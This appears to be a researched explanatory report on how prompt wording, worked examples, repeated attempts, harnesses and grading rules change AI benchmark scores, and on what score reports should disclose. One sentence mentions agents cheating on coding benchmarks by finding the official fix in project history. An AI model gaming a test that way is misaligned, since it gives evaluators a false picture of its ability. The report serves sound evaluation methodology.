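# How Prompt Engineering and Repeated Attempts Raise AI Benchmark Scores, and What Score Reports Should Disclose

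## What a benchmark score depends on

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models, consisting of a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the model's output. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and the public usually sees the result as a single percentage. Benchmarks have long influenced the direction of the field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the AI systems of the time did no better than plain statistical methods on a 1987 speech benchmark, which helped bring on a long slump in funding. ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, helped end the slump in 2012.

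The best-known benchmarks today test large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their scores depend on the model, but also on how the tester words the instructions, whether the tester adds worked examples or better tools, and how many tries the model gets at each question. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows how the tester produced it.

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. The items stand in for something broader that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The grader is whatever applies the metric, which may be a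 few lines of code, a suite of software tests, a second language model or a person. Exact matching is the most common method. In the review, 81% of the benchmarks used it at least in part, while 17% used a language model as judge.

### One question, from template to mark

Suppose a science benchmark includes this question: "A rigid, sealed tank holds an ideal gas. If the gas's temperature rises from 300 to 600 kelvin, what happens to its pressure?" The options are that it halves (A), stays the same (B), doubles (C) or quadruples (D), and the answer key lists C.

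A benchmark score depends on which items the tester includes, and testers sometimes drop items. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

Next the tester inserts the question into a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every item. It might look like this:

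```
Answer the multiple-choice question below. Work through it first,
then finish with a line of the form "Answer: X".

{question}
A) {option A}
B) {option B}
C) {option C}
D) {option D}
```

The tank problem could be presented with different wording. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared the prompt templates in four software libraries for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. One library's template includes an instruction to think step by step but doesn't specify an answer format. Another also includes that instruction but requires a last line in a fixed form. A third puts the question first and calls for only a letter at the end. The libraries also differ in the system message, a standing instruction that precedes the question. Some send none, and others send one that describes the model as a helpful assistant.

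The tester can also put few-shot examples, which are solved sample items, before the tank question. These were once nearly necessary because a model fresh from its initial training on text just continues whatever it receives, and the examples gave it a pattern to continue. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says the customary number was five examples for the knowledge test MMLU and eight for GSM8K. He says that by early 2025 everyone had moved to zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples, for models trained to follow instructions.

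Then the model generates its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. At 1, it picks each token with the probability the model assigned it. The default temperatures in the four libraries are 0, 0.5 and 1. Some developers don't let users change the temperature. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, used 1 throughout and notes that several OpenAI reasoning models accept no other value.

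Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, also have a setting for reasoning effort. More effort generally raises scores and costs more, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. When Epoch AI used an intermediary to reach one open model, one of the companies hosting the model never received the correct effort setting, and all three effort levels performed the same. A cap on response length also affects scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* allowed five tokens for multiple-choice items, enough for a letter but no working. Combined with the template above, that cap would cut the model off before it reached its answer.

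Suppose the tester sends the tank question five times and gets C, C, B, C and D. The item's score depends on how the tester combines these responses. It is 0.6 if the tester averages the attempts, 1 if the most frequent answer counts (a majority vote), 1 if any correct attempt is enough (pass@k), and 0 if all five must be correct (pass^k). The International Network tells testers to document the rule because it changes what they are measuring.

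The last step, grading, also affects the score. If a response ends "so the pressure doubles, which is option C", a program that searches for the string "Answer: C" will mark it wrong even if C is correct. Testers can avoid this problem by skipping text generation and taking whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability. Lambert describes this as the standard method for models early in training, whereas generating a response and extracting the answer has been standard for finished models since about 2024.

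A score also depends on how refusals are counted. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that the model claude-sonnet-4-5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. If a model refused that many and answered 300 of the other 334 correctly (an invented figure), it would score 30% with refusals counted as wrong and about 90% with refusals left out.

For the question-and-answer stage, the evidence on how much these choices affect scores ranges from almost no effect to a drop to zero. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model on GPQA Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread too small to distinguish from chance on 198 items. *Augur* (2026), which describes a tool for rehearsing reactions to product decisions, reports a much larger effect. The tool's fine-tuned model had to pick one of five permitted actions. It scored 73%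 with the prompt used in training but 0% with a generic prompt, because it named actions that were not on the list. The test may have been tiny (the reported 54.5% and 72.7% are what 6 and 8 out of 11 would give), but the drop is large even for a test of that size.

### When the model works as an agent

The harness is the software that sends the items, handles retries and collects the answers. For the tank question, it is little more than a loop. An agent is a model that runs commands and edits files over many steps. Its harness also supplies the tools and controls how much of the earlier work the model sees, so it has more influence on the score. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching only the harness changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

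For this reason, Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, which covers a benchmark of command-line tasks, lists results for pairs of model and agent software. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Fable 5 scores 83.8% with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and 80.5% with the Terminus 2 harness. Each figure has a margin of 2.3 points, so these scores don't show which harness is better. Lambert cites a much larger difference from a report on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. In one environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one.

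A benchmark score also depends on the computing resources and time the agent gets. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers kept the model, harness and tasks fixed on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the machine resources, such as memory. Removing strict resource limits raised the score by 6 points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, fewer tasks crashed but the success rate barely changed, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, successes rose faster than crashes fell, because the agent could install large packages and run heavy test suites. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. Longer time limits can also raise scores. In reruns that Lambert cites, limits three to five times longer added 6 to 15 points to GPT-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2.

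### The score as a function of two things

A score is a function of the model, $M$, and the evaluation conditions, $C$, which comprise everything else that can affect the result: prompt, examples, tools, settings, attempts, selection rule and grading. "Model M scores 70%" may well be true, but it is incomplete without the conditions, just as "water boils at 90 degrees" is incomplete without the altitude.

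The usual reference point is the first-attempt score, or pass@1. Let $p_i(M,C)$ be the probability that a single attempt by the model on item $i$, under the stated conditions, earns a correct mark. For a benchmark of $N$ items,

$$\text{pass@1}(M,C)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(M,C).$$

Testers can't observe these probabilities directly, so they estimate them. If the model makes $m$ independent attempts at each item and succeeds $c_i$ times on item $i$, the estimate is the average of $c_i/m$ over all items. Despite its name, a first-attempt score may use many attempts per item, as long as each counts separately and nobody picks among them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses this definition and criticizes most researchers for reporting scores from a single attempt per item ($m = 1$).

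Test conditions can change even when the same company reports results on the same benchmark. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* tracks Anthropic's SWE-bench Verified results across releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 489 of the 500 tasks and had a planning tool. Claude 4 attempted all 500, without that tool and with reasoning turned off. Opus 4.6 had reasoning on, and its results were averaged over 25 trials. For Opus 4.7, the number of trials went back to 5. The trend in these scores therefore reflects changes in the tests as well as better models.

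### How much of a score is chance

Even with $C$ fixed, an observed score is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the benchmark's makers could have used. When every mark is 0 or 1, the standard error of an observed accuracy $p$ on $N$ items is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For 70% on 200 items this gives $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/200}\approx0.032$, or about 3.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 64% to 76%. If a second model scores 74% on the same 200 items, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, assuming the two results are unrelated. It falls to about 3.2 points if the models tend to miss the same items, with a correlation of 0.5 between their marks. Miller recommends accounting for this correlation. Either way, the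 four-point lead could be due to chance.

The formula accounts for luck both in which items ended up in the benchmark and in how the attempts went. Rerunning the same items shows only the luck in the attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open model, ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one of their two harnesses, the model's mean score was 23.9%. The formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points for that score, while the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Scores still ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, although nothing changed between runs.

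Repeated attempts reduce only the part of the error that comes from variation between attempts. In one of Miller's examples, where item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, two attempts per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds there, and reducing it further requires more items. Related items also provide less information than the same number of independent items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

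Setting the temperature to 0 does not eliminate variation between runs, partly because the software and hardware that run the model introduce small variations. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs at temperature 0 varied about as much as their other runs. The setting also changed the performance they were measuring. On one harness, the coding model DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

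More refined statistical models exist, and NIST, the US standards institute, has tried one on 22 AI models in its report AI 800-3. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Three meanings of "inflated"

People who call a benchmark score inflated may be making any of three complaints, and the remedy depends on which one they mean.

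A benchmark score can mislead in three ways. It may be lucky, meaning higher than the average of repeated runs under the same conditions. It may be correct for its conditions but mistaken for something else, most often a first-attempt score. Or it may be compared with a rival's score from less favourable conditions. A lucky score is a wrong estimate, but the number can be accurate in the other two cases.

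High scores can also have causes outside the scope of this report. Test questions may leak into the training data, so that the model partly remembers the answers. An agent may also cheat, for instance by finding the official fix in a project's history instead of working out how to repair the bug.

The Qwen3-32B runs show how luck can raise a reported score. A tester who ran the model ten times and published only the best result would report 26.4%, although the model's average is 23.9%. If a tester instead tries ten prompts on the same items and publishes the best score, that score reflects both the same kind of luck and any real improvement from the winning prompt.

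Suppose a tester finds a better prompt that raises a model's score from 62% to 70%, the gain holds up on fresh items, and any user could copy the prompt. The 70% does not seem inflated, because the model solves more items with that prompt, much as a person may do better on a clearly worded exam. But people can still draw the wrong conclusions from the score. If the report omits the prompt, someone who keeps using the old one will get worse results than they expect. A comparison with a rival model is also unfair if the rival was tested with the old prompt and would have gained as much from the new one.

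In the *Augur* result, the lower figure is the misleading one. The 0% score under the generic prompt mostly measured whether the model kept to a list of permitted answers, rather than the quality of its judgement. A low score is also misleading when an agent crashes under a strict memory limit on a task it could have finished. No set of conditions is neutral, so anyone who calls a score inflated needs to specify the conditions they are comparing it with.

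Voting over repeated attempts can change which model ranks higher, even when the announcement discloses it. In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced that its Grok 3 model scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same sentence specified "cons@64", which means that the model answers each question 64 times and submits its most frequent answer. On single attempts Grok 3 scored 77.3%, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*. MathArena, an independent site for competition mathematics, listed OpenAI's rival model, o3-mini (high), at 86.6%. Grok 3 therefore ranks above o3-mini (high) only when its score comes from the 64-answer vote.

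Tech Edition's *Did xAI mislead the public about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025) reports that an OpenAI employee accused xAI of publishing misleading results, and that an xAI co-founder replied that the company had reported its data accurately. Both could be right. Nothing suggests that 93.3% was a fluke for a vote over 64 answers, but a reader who doesn't know that "cons@64" refers to such a vote will expect about 93% from asking once, when 77% is the better guess.

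A label would not make the comparison fair, though. MathArena's practice of averaging separate runs suggests that the 86.6% was a first-attempt score. If so, the chart compared 64 attempts with one, and a fair comparison would use 64-attempt voting for both models or for neither. Even then, the ranking would be somewhat uncertain, because the AIME has only 30 questions a year, in two papers of 15, and a score near 80% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 7 points.

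## How instructions and worked examples change the score

Prompt engineering means adjusting the text around a question until a model answers it better. It is far cheaper than training a new model, and usually cheaper than collecting 64 answers to every question, as xAI did for Grok 3. Published estimates of its effect on benchmark scores range from less than one point to more than 70, partly because they come from different generations of models. The estimates also mix two effects, since some prompts help the model solve the problem and others only help the grading software find the answer.

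### Wording and layout

The largest estimates date from 2023, when Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested the effect of changing only a prompt's layout in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They used software to vary the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the punctuation after each label, the spacing between fields and the numbering style of the answer options, while keeping the words the same. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten layouts at random, put one or five worked examples in the prompt, and recorded the spread, which is the accuracy under the best layout minus that under the worst.

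The median spread was 7.5 points. The paper's headline figure of 76 points is the most extreme result for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Spreads remained substantial with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions).

Changing the layout could also reverse which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one layout, the other model led by at least two points under another layout 14% of the time. In about three quarters of those reversals, both leads were too large to attribute to chance on 1,000 questions. A layout that helped one model often didn't help another, so testing every model with the same template, which is usually considered fair, can still favour one of them.

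A bracket may affect the score partly because of the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models that answer questions about images. They used 48 layouts, combining four labelling styles for the options, four kinds of punctuation around the label and three separators between options. They also rotated the order of the options to cancel out any preference a model had for, say, the first option. On one dataset, changing the layout raised the model LLaVA-OV's score by nearly 50 points and moved it from second-lowest to first place.

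Some tokenizers split "(A)" into the two tokens "(A" and ")", so the token "A" never occurs in the prompt, although the model has to output it as its answer. Models with such tokenizers often scored lower under the layouts that caused this. Gemma-3's tokenizer kept the letter separate in every layout, and its scores varied least among the seven models. This suggests a link between tokenization and score variation, but seven models is a small sample.

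### Three scores for one model on MMLU

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA-65B had a far lower MMLU score on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the testing software. The three programs in use all included five worked examples, and their prompts looked almost alike, but one left out the opening line that names the subject, and two put "Question:" before the question.

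The scoring rules differed more. The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities of the four letters A to D and took the highest. Stanford's program, HELM, required the model to produce the letter as text, so a model whose most likely next token was some unrelated word got no credit. The January 2023 version of the Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. Hugging Face ran all three on the same models, with these results in percent:

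| Model | Original (letters compared) | HELM (letter generated) | EleutherAI, January 2023 (full answers compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B scores 15 points lower under the third rule and loses first place to Falcon-40B. GPT-NeoX-20B, the weakest model, scores higher under that rule. It gets 33% on full answers but only about what random guessing among four options would give when it has to pick a letter, perhaps because it had some of the knowledge but couldn't match an answer to its letter. The first two columns are nearly equal, so the small differences between those two prompts hardly mattered, and most of the 15-point drop probably comes from the scoring rule. EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote their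 version to match the original, and Hugging Face began recalculating the leaderboard.

Standardizing the prompt is the obvious remedy. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes one attempt. The testers used the same five examples per subject for every major model and published all the raw prompts, but they had to make an exception to their common prompt for Claude.

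### Correct answers that the grader cannot read

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often a grading program fails to find the answer in a model's response. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times in each of five formats, for 140,000 responses in all. The formats were the bare answer, a JSON object (a strict machine-readable notation), labelled lines, labelled lines between special markers, and reasoning followed by an answer line. The index is a model's accuracy under its best format minus its accuracy under its worst, and a companion index is the same difference in the share of responses that the grader could read.

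Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the choice of format changed accuracy by 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4, 55 for Gemma-2-9B, 22 for Mistral-7B and only 2 for Qwen-2.5-72B. For example, when the prompt asked Phi-4 for a JSON object without markdown, the formatting code that chat models use, 85% of its responses still began with the markdown for a code block. The grader could read 2.8% of the responses and marked 0.7% correct, far worse than guessing.

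Over all combinations of model, task and format, a ten-point rise in the share of readable responses went with a rise of about eight points in accuracy. Some of this is arithmetic. If $P$ is the share of readable responses and $a$ is the share of those that are correct, then accuracy is

$$A = P \times a,$$

because every unreadable response counts as wrong. A slope of about 0.8 is what one would expect if the format changed only readability and about 80% of readable answers were right. The format did have some effect beyond that, since certain formats raised accuracy even when nearly all responses were already readable.

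Mehta's settings probably enlarged the losses. Mehta capped responses at 24 tokens, which is barely enough for one sentence of reasoning, let alone the answer line that was supposed to follow. Whether Phi-4's JSON failures matter depends on what the score is for. They matter to a company that feeds the output straight into a database, because the model didn't follow an explicit instruction. Someone who wants to know whether Phi-4 can answer science questions should ignore the JSON result, much as they should ignore the 0% that the *Augur* model scored under a generic prompt.

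Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that grading accounts for much of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates written by GPT-4o, and graded the results in two ways. The first was each benchmark's traditional method, which for multiple choice meant comparing the probabilities of the options. In the second, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the written response and decided whether it matched the answer key.

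On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under the traditional probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. With the worst template, the probability method therefore scored the model no better than guessing, although the model could write the right answer nine times in ten.

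Model rankings also became more consistent across prompt templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the four small open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. The higher figure of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond includes three commercial models and has no equivalent under the old method. Rankings also tend to be more stable when models are further apart in ability.

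The experiment changes two things at once, since the models wrote free text for the judge but only assigned probabilities under the traditional method. Its result still fits the rest of the evidence. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the judge and a rule-based grader that uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions gave equally stable rankings (0.96 each). The grader therefore does not need to be a language model, provided that it accepts every correct form of the answer. Sclar and colleagues mostly used the probability method, which Hua and colleagues found so unstable. Sclar and colleagues found even larger spreads when they compared the model's text with the expected answer, but that comparison was also rigid.

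Human annotators also checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, 86% of questions got the same verdict every time. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% did. The other 48% of those hard questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, but the average barely moved because gains and losses cancelled. A benchmark score can therefore stay stable while the results on many individual questions change, which matters more to somebody who asks a question once.

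### What few-shot examples do

Few-shot examples give a model a pattern to continue, and they can also supply information it lacks, such as how a dataset's makers distinguish two categories.

Models without instruction tuning benefit most from examples. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, reports gains of ten points or more for some untuned models, while tuned ones gained little and sometimes scored lower. It also found almost no difference between random examples and examples retrieved for their similarity to the question.

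Specialist tasks can be an exception. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) reports that 16 examples raised GPT-4o's score on questions about materials science images from 52% to 74%. The same approach gave inconsistent results for Gemini-1.5-Pro and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score, so testers can't assume that examples help, even on specialist tasks.

The order of the examples also affects the score. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the same examples caused large swings in scores, and the best order for one model often failed to carry over to another. Later work found that order matters much less with hundreds of examples.

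Su and colleagues kept the questions and examples the same and changed the separator, the character between one example and the next. They tried 30 separators, including the newline, the comma and the hash sign. On MMLU, accuracy ranged from 34% to 52% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 31% to 60% for Gemma-2-9B and from 64% to 80% for Llama-3.1-70B. They could put any of the smaller models they compared in first place by choosing the separator. On ARC-Challenge, each model's accuracy varied by only 2 to 10 points.

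GPT-4o had the widest MMLU spread, from 33% to 79%, mostly because of one separator, the question mark. Its mean score over the 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark gave the lowest score, 36 points below the mean, and accounts for more than half of the variance ($36.3^2/30\approx44$ out of $8.8^2\approx77$). GPT-4o evidently handled most separators adequately but did badly with the question mark, which is confusing when placed between two quiz questions.

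Among the open models, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52% with a newline between examples, the most ordinary choice, but averaged 40% across all separators. Telling the model which separator the prompt used raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 50% to 64% and Llama-3.1-70B's on a common-sense test from 52% to 78%, apparently because the models had been failing to recognize where one example ended. In a simpler task, where Llama-3.1-8B had to look up a key in a list, the right key's measured influence on the output was 25% higher with newlines than with spaces.

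These accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from answers the grader couldn't read, so a more lenient grader might have narrowed the spreads. The risk to published scores is also smaller than the figures suggest, since few testers would separate examples with an ampersand. Su and colleagues recommend a newline or an exclamation mark, and an ordinary template would use a newline anyway.

### Medprompt

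Medprompt, the most successful piece of prompt engineering from this period, combined worked examples with two other techniques. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used it to test whether GPT-4, with no further training, could beat models specially trained for medicine. The main test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With five fixed examples, GPT-4 scored 81.4%, below the 86.5% scored by Google's medically trained Med-PaLM 2. With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2%.

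Medprompt begins with a separate set of practice questions with known answers. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each one, and the software discards the ones it answers incorrectly. For each test question, the software computes a vector of numbers that represents the question's meaning, finds the five remaining practice questions with the nearest vectors, and adds them to the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt uses the most frequent answer.

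Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, contributed the most, adding 3.4 points. A model that generates one token at a time can work out little if its first token must be the answer, so it helps to write the reasoning first. Few-shot examples and voting over shuffled options each added about 2.2 points. These figures are approximate because they depend on the order in which the researchers added the components. GPT-4 also scored higher with examples that used its own reasoning than with examples that used reasoning written by clinicians (86.9% against 83.8%, without voting).

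A prompt refined on one test for long enough may end up suiting only that test's questions. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues set aside a random fifth of each dataset and didn't look at it until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on these held-out items and 90.6% on the rest. On exams outside the nine original datasets, including law, accounting and nursing, it beat a plain zero-shot prompt by 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 points on the medical datasets.

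The improvement was therefore real in the sense that it also appeared on new questions of the same kind. Achieving it took much more computation than the 81.4% baseline, because each question required five calls, each with long worked examples.

### Reasoning models need less help

A year later, most of the same team repeated the tests with o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain zero-shot prompt. On a Japanese medical licensing exam held after o1-preview's training data ended, it scored 98.2%, against 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. The Medprompt score was still higher on one medical section of MMLU (95.8% to 93.6%).

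Since o1-preview was a better model, those comparisons are weak evidence about prompting. The more useful tests applied Medprompt's components to o1-preview. Adding five examples significantly lowered its MedQA score, and examples lowered its average score across all the benchmarks. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly. Voting over several answers helped on every benchmark but raised the cost. On MedQA, GPT-4o scored 88% with a few examples for roughly $5 and 92% with Medprompt for roughly $50, while o1-preview with five votes scored 96% for roughly $500.

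Later work mostly agrees that few-shot examples often don't raise scores. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that zero-shot prompts matched or beat eight worked examples in most combinations of model and dataset, even when software chose the examples to suit the question. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in unrealistic versions of everyday situations, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them. Some non-reasoning models fell further. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, though Qwen-2.5-72B stayed close to 100%.

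*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that examples with reasoning taken from a dataset significantly degrade the performance of reasoning models. Examples written by models do less damage, but the most advanced reasoning model in the study still scored lower with them than with a zero-shot prompt. The paper's explanation is that an example both guides and distracts the model, which has to imitate a style, follow a format and take in extra text. Once the guidance is of little help, the distraction outweighs it. A tester who still uses few-shot prompts as the standard baseline will therefore underestimate a reasoning model, and a new method compared with that baseline will look better than it is.

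On text classification, however, *TextReasoningBench* (2026) reports that four examples improved GPT-5.2's results by 1% to 3% in most cases and by nearly 4% on a sarcasm test. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, although it lost about 4% on one task. Annotators disagree about what counts as sarcasm, so the model can learn from examples how these particular annotators judge it, which it could not work out by reasoning. For reasoning models, examples therefore seem worthwhile mainly when they provide information that reasoning cannot. On mathematics, science and exam questions, the default should be zero-shot.

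Asking the same models to think step by step no longer helps much. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* reports only a marginal gain for models already trained to reason, and OpenAI advised o1 users against such requests. A prompt can still affect the score by changing how long the model reasons. When Nori and colleagues told o1-preview to take its time, it generated more reasoning and tended to score higher than when they told it to hurry. Newer models have a setting for reasoning length, so the prompt's wording matters less than it did.

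Asking for step-by-step reasoning has less consistent effects on models that handle images. In *FewMMBench*, it lowered the score of every model tested. On the materials images, it raised most models' scores a little but lowered the scores of two of the strongest.

### How much the prompt matters for recent models

The most extensive recent case for concern is *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and two universities. It altered the prompts of eight existing benchmarks in ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Some changes affected single words, such as typos, split words and extra spaces. Others padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or paraphrased the question. A language model checked a sample of every kind of change, and three experts checked those most likely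 to damage the meaning. In 99.8% of the cases, all the necessary information had survived.

The table shows the loss in accuracy, in points, on the six multiple-choice benchmarks when models were prompted without few-shot examples. Each figure is the loss from the most harmful change in the group, averaged over the benchmarks, so a typical change lowers accuracy less.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
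|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words lower every model's score, including those of the commercial models. This matters for anyone whose users type carelessly, but it has little bearing on published scores, because benchmark questions normally have no added typos. The other three columns are closer to the choices that testers make. In those columns, the smallest Llama model loses up to 22 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 loses less than two in any of them.

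GPT-5 lost nearly six points to paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and asked for only the letter of the answer, and they warn that this understates what the model can do. The paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, might also hurt some models more than others. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-5 would lose as much with full reasoning, but a test on Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that reasoning doesn't fully prevent such losses. Step-by-step reasoning raised that model's accuracy, but its average loss from three kinds of word-level damage only shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

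*Brittlebench* reports that a single change to the prompt alters the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change of order, including two neighbours trading places, so the rank correlations are more informative. With six models, one swap of neighbours lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.94, and two separate swaps lower it to 0.89. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations between 0.87 and 0.91, equivalent to about two such swaps. Quotation marks and blank lines gave 0.63 to 0.67, which is roughly what happens when one model moves three places. Shifts that large would change how readers interpret a leaderboard, while the smaller ones would mostly reorder models that were already close.

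Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from the prompt. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, over all items and all versions of the prompt. The variance of $Y$ splits into two parts,

$$\text{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}},$$

where $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between items in the share of versions answered correctly, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average variance within an item. Take two models that both score 50%. If one always solves the same half of the items, all its variance belongs to the items. If the other solves every item under half of the prompts, all its variance belongs to the prompts. For most of the open models about half of the variance came from the prompts, and for the commercial models more than a quarter.

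These shares are upper limits because each prompt was run only once, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ includes variation that would appear on a rerun of the same prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues found that such variation persists even at temperature 0. The prompt's share was largest on MMLU and GPQA and smaller on ARC-Challenge. This matches the human annotations in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where verdicts often changed with the template on GPQA Diamond but seldom did on ARC-Challenge. A likely reason is that a model that has to guess will guess differently when the prompt changes. The two papers draw opposite conclusions, but their data seem to conflict less than their titles suggest, because one mainly describes individual answers and the other the average.

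OpenAI's gpt-oss, run at high reasoning effort, scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that the prompt may have little effect when a reasoning model is free to reason. Epoch AI adds that repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much, and that developers' published scores on this benchmark agree with independent runs. The prompt could still have some effect. The benchmark has so few questions that two unrelated scores in this range would have to differ by about 8 points to rule out chance. Comparing scores on the same questions lowers that threshold, but a real effect of three or four points could still go unnoticed.

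There is good evidence that prompts can change scores by 10 points or more for small open models and for models without instruction tuning, particularly when the prompt contains few-shot examples, the model must answer with a bare letter, or the grader accepts only one wording. For reasoning models that are allowed to reason at length and whose grader accepts varied wording, the evidence suggests a change of at most a few points on question-and-answer tests. This evidence is thin, comes from few models, and doesn't cover agents, whose prompts come bundled with a harness. Commercial models that answer without reasoning fall somewhere in between.

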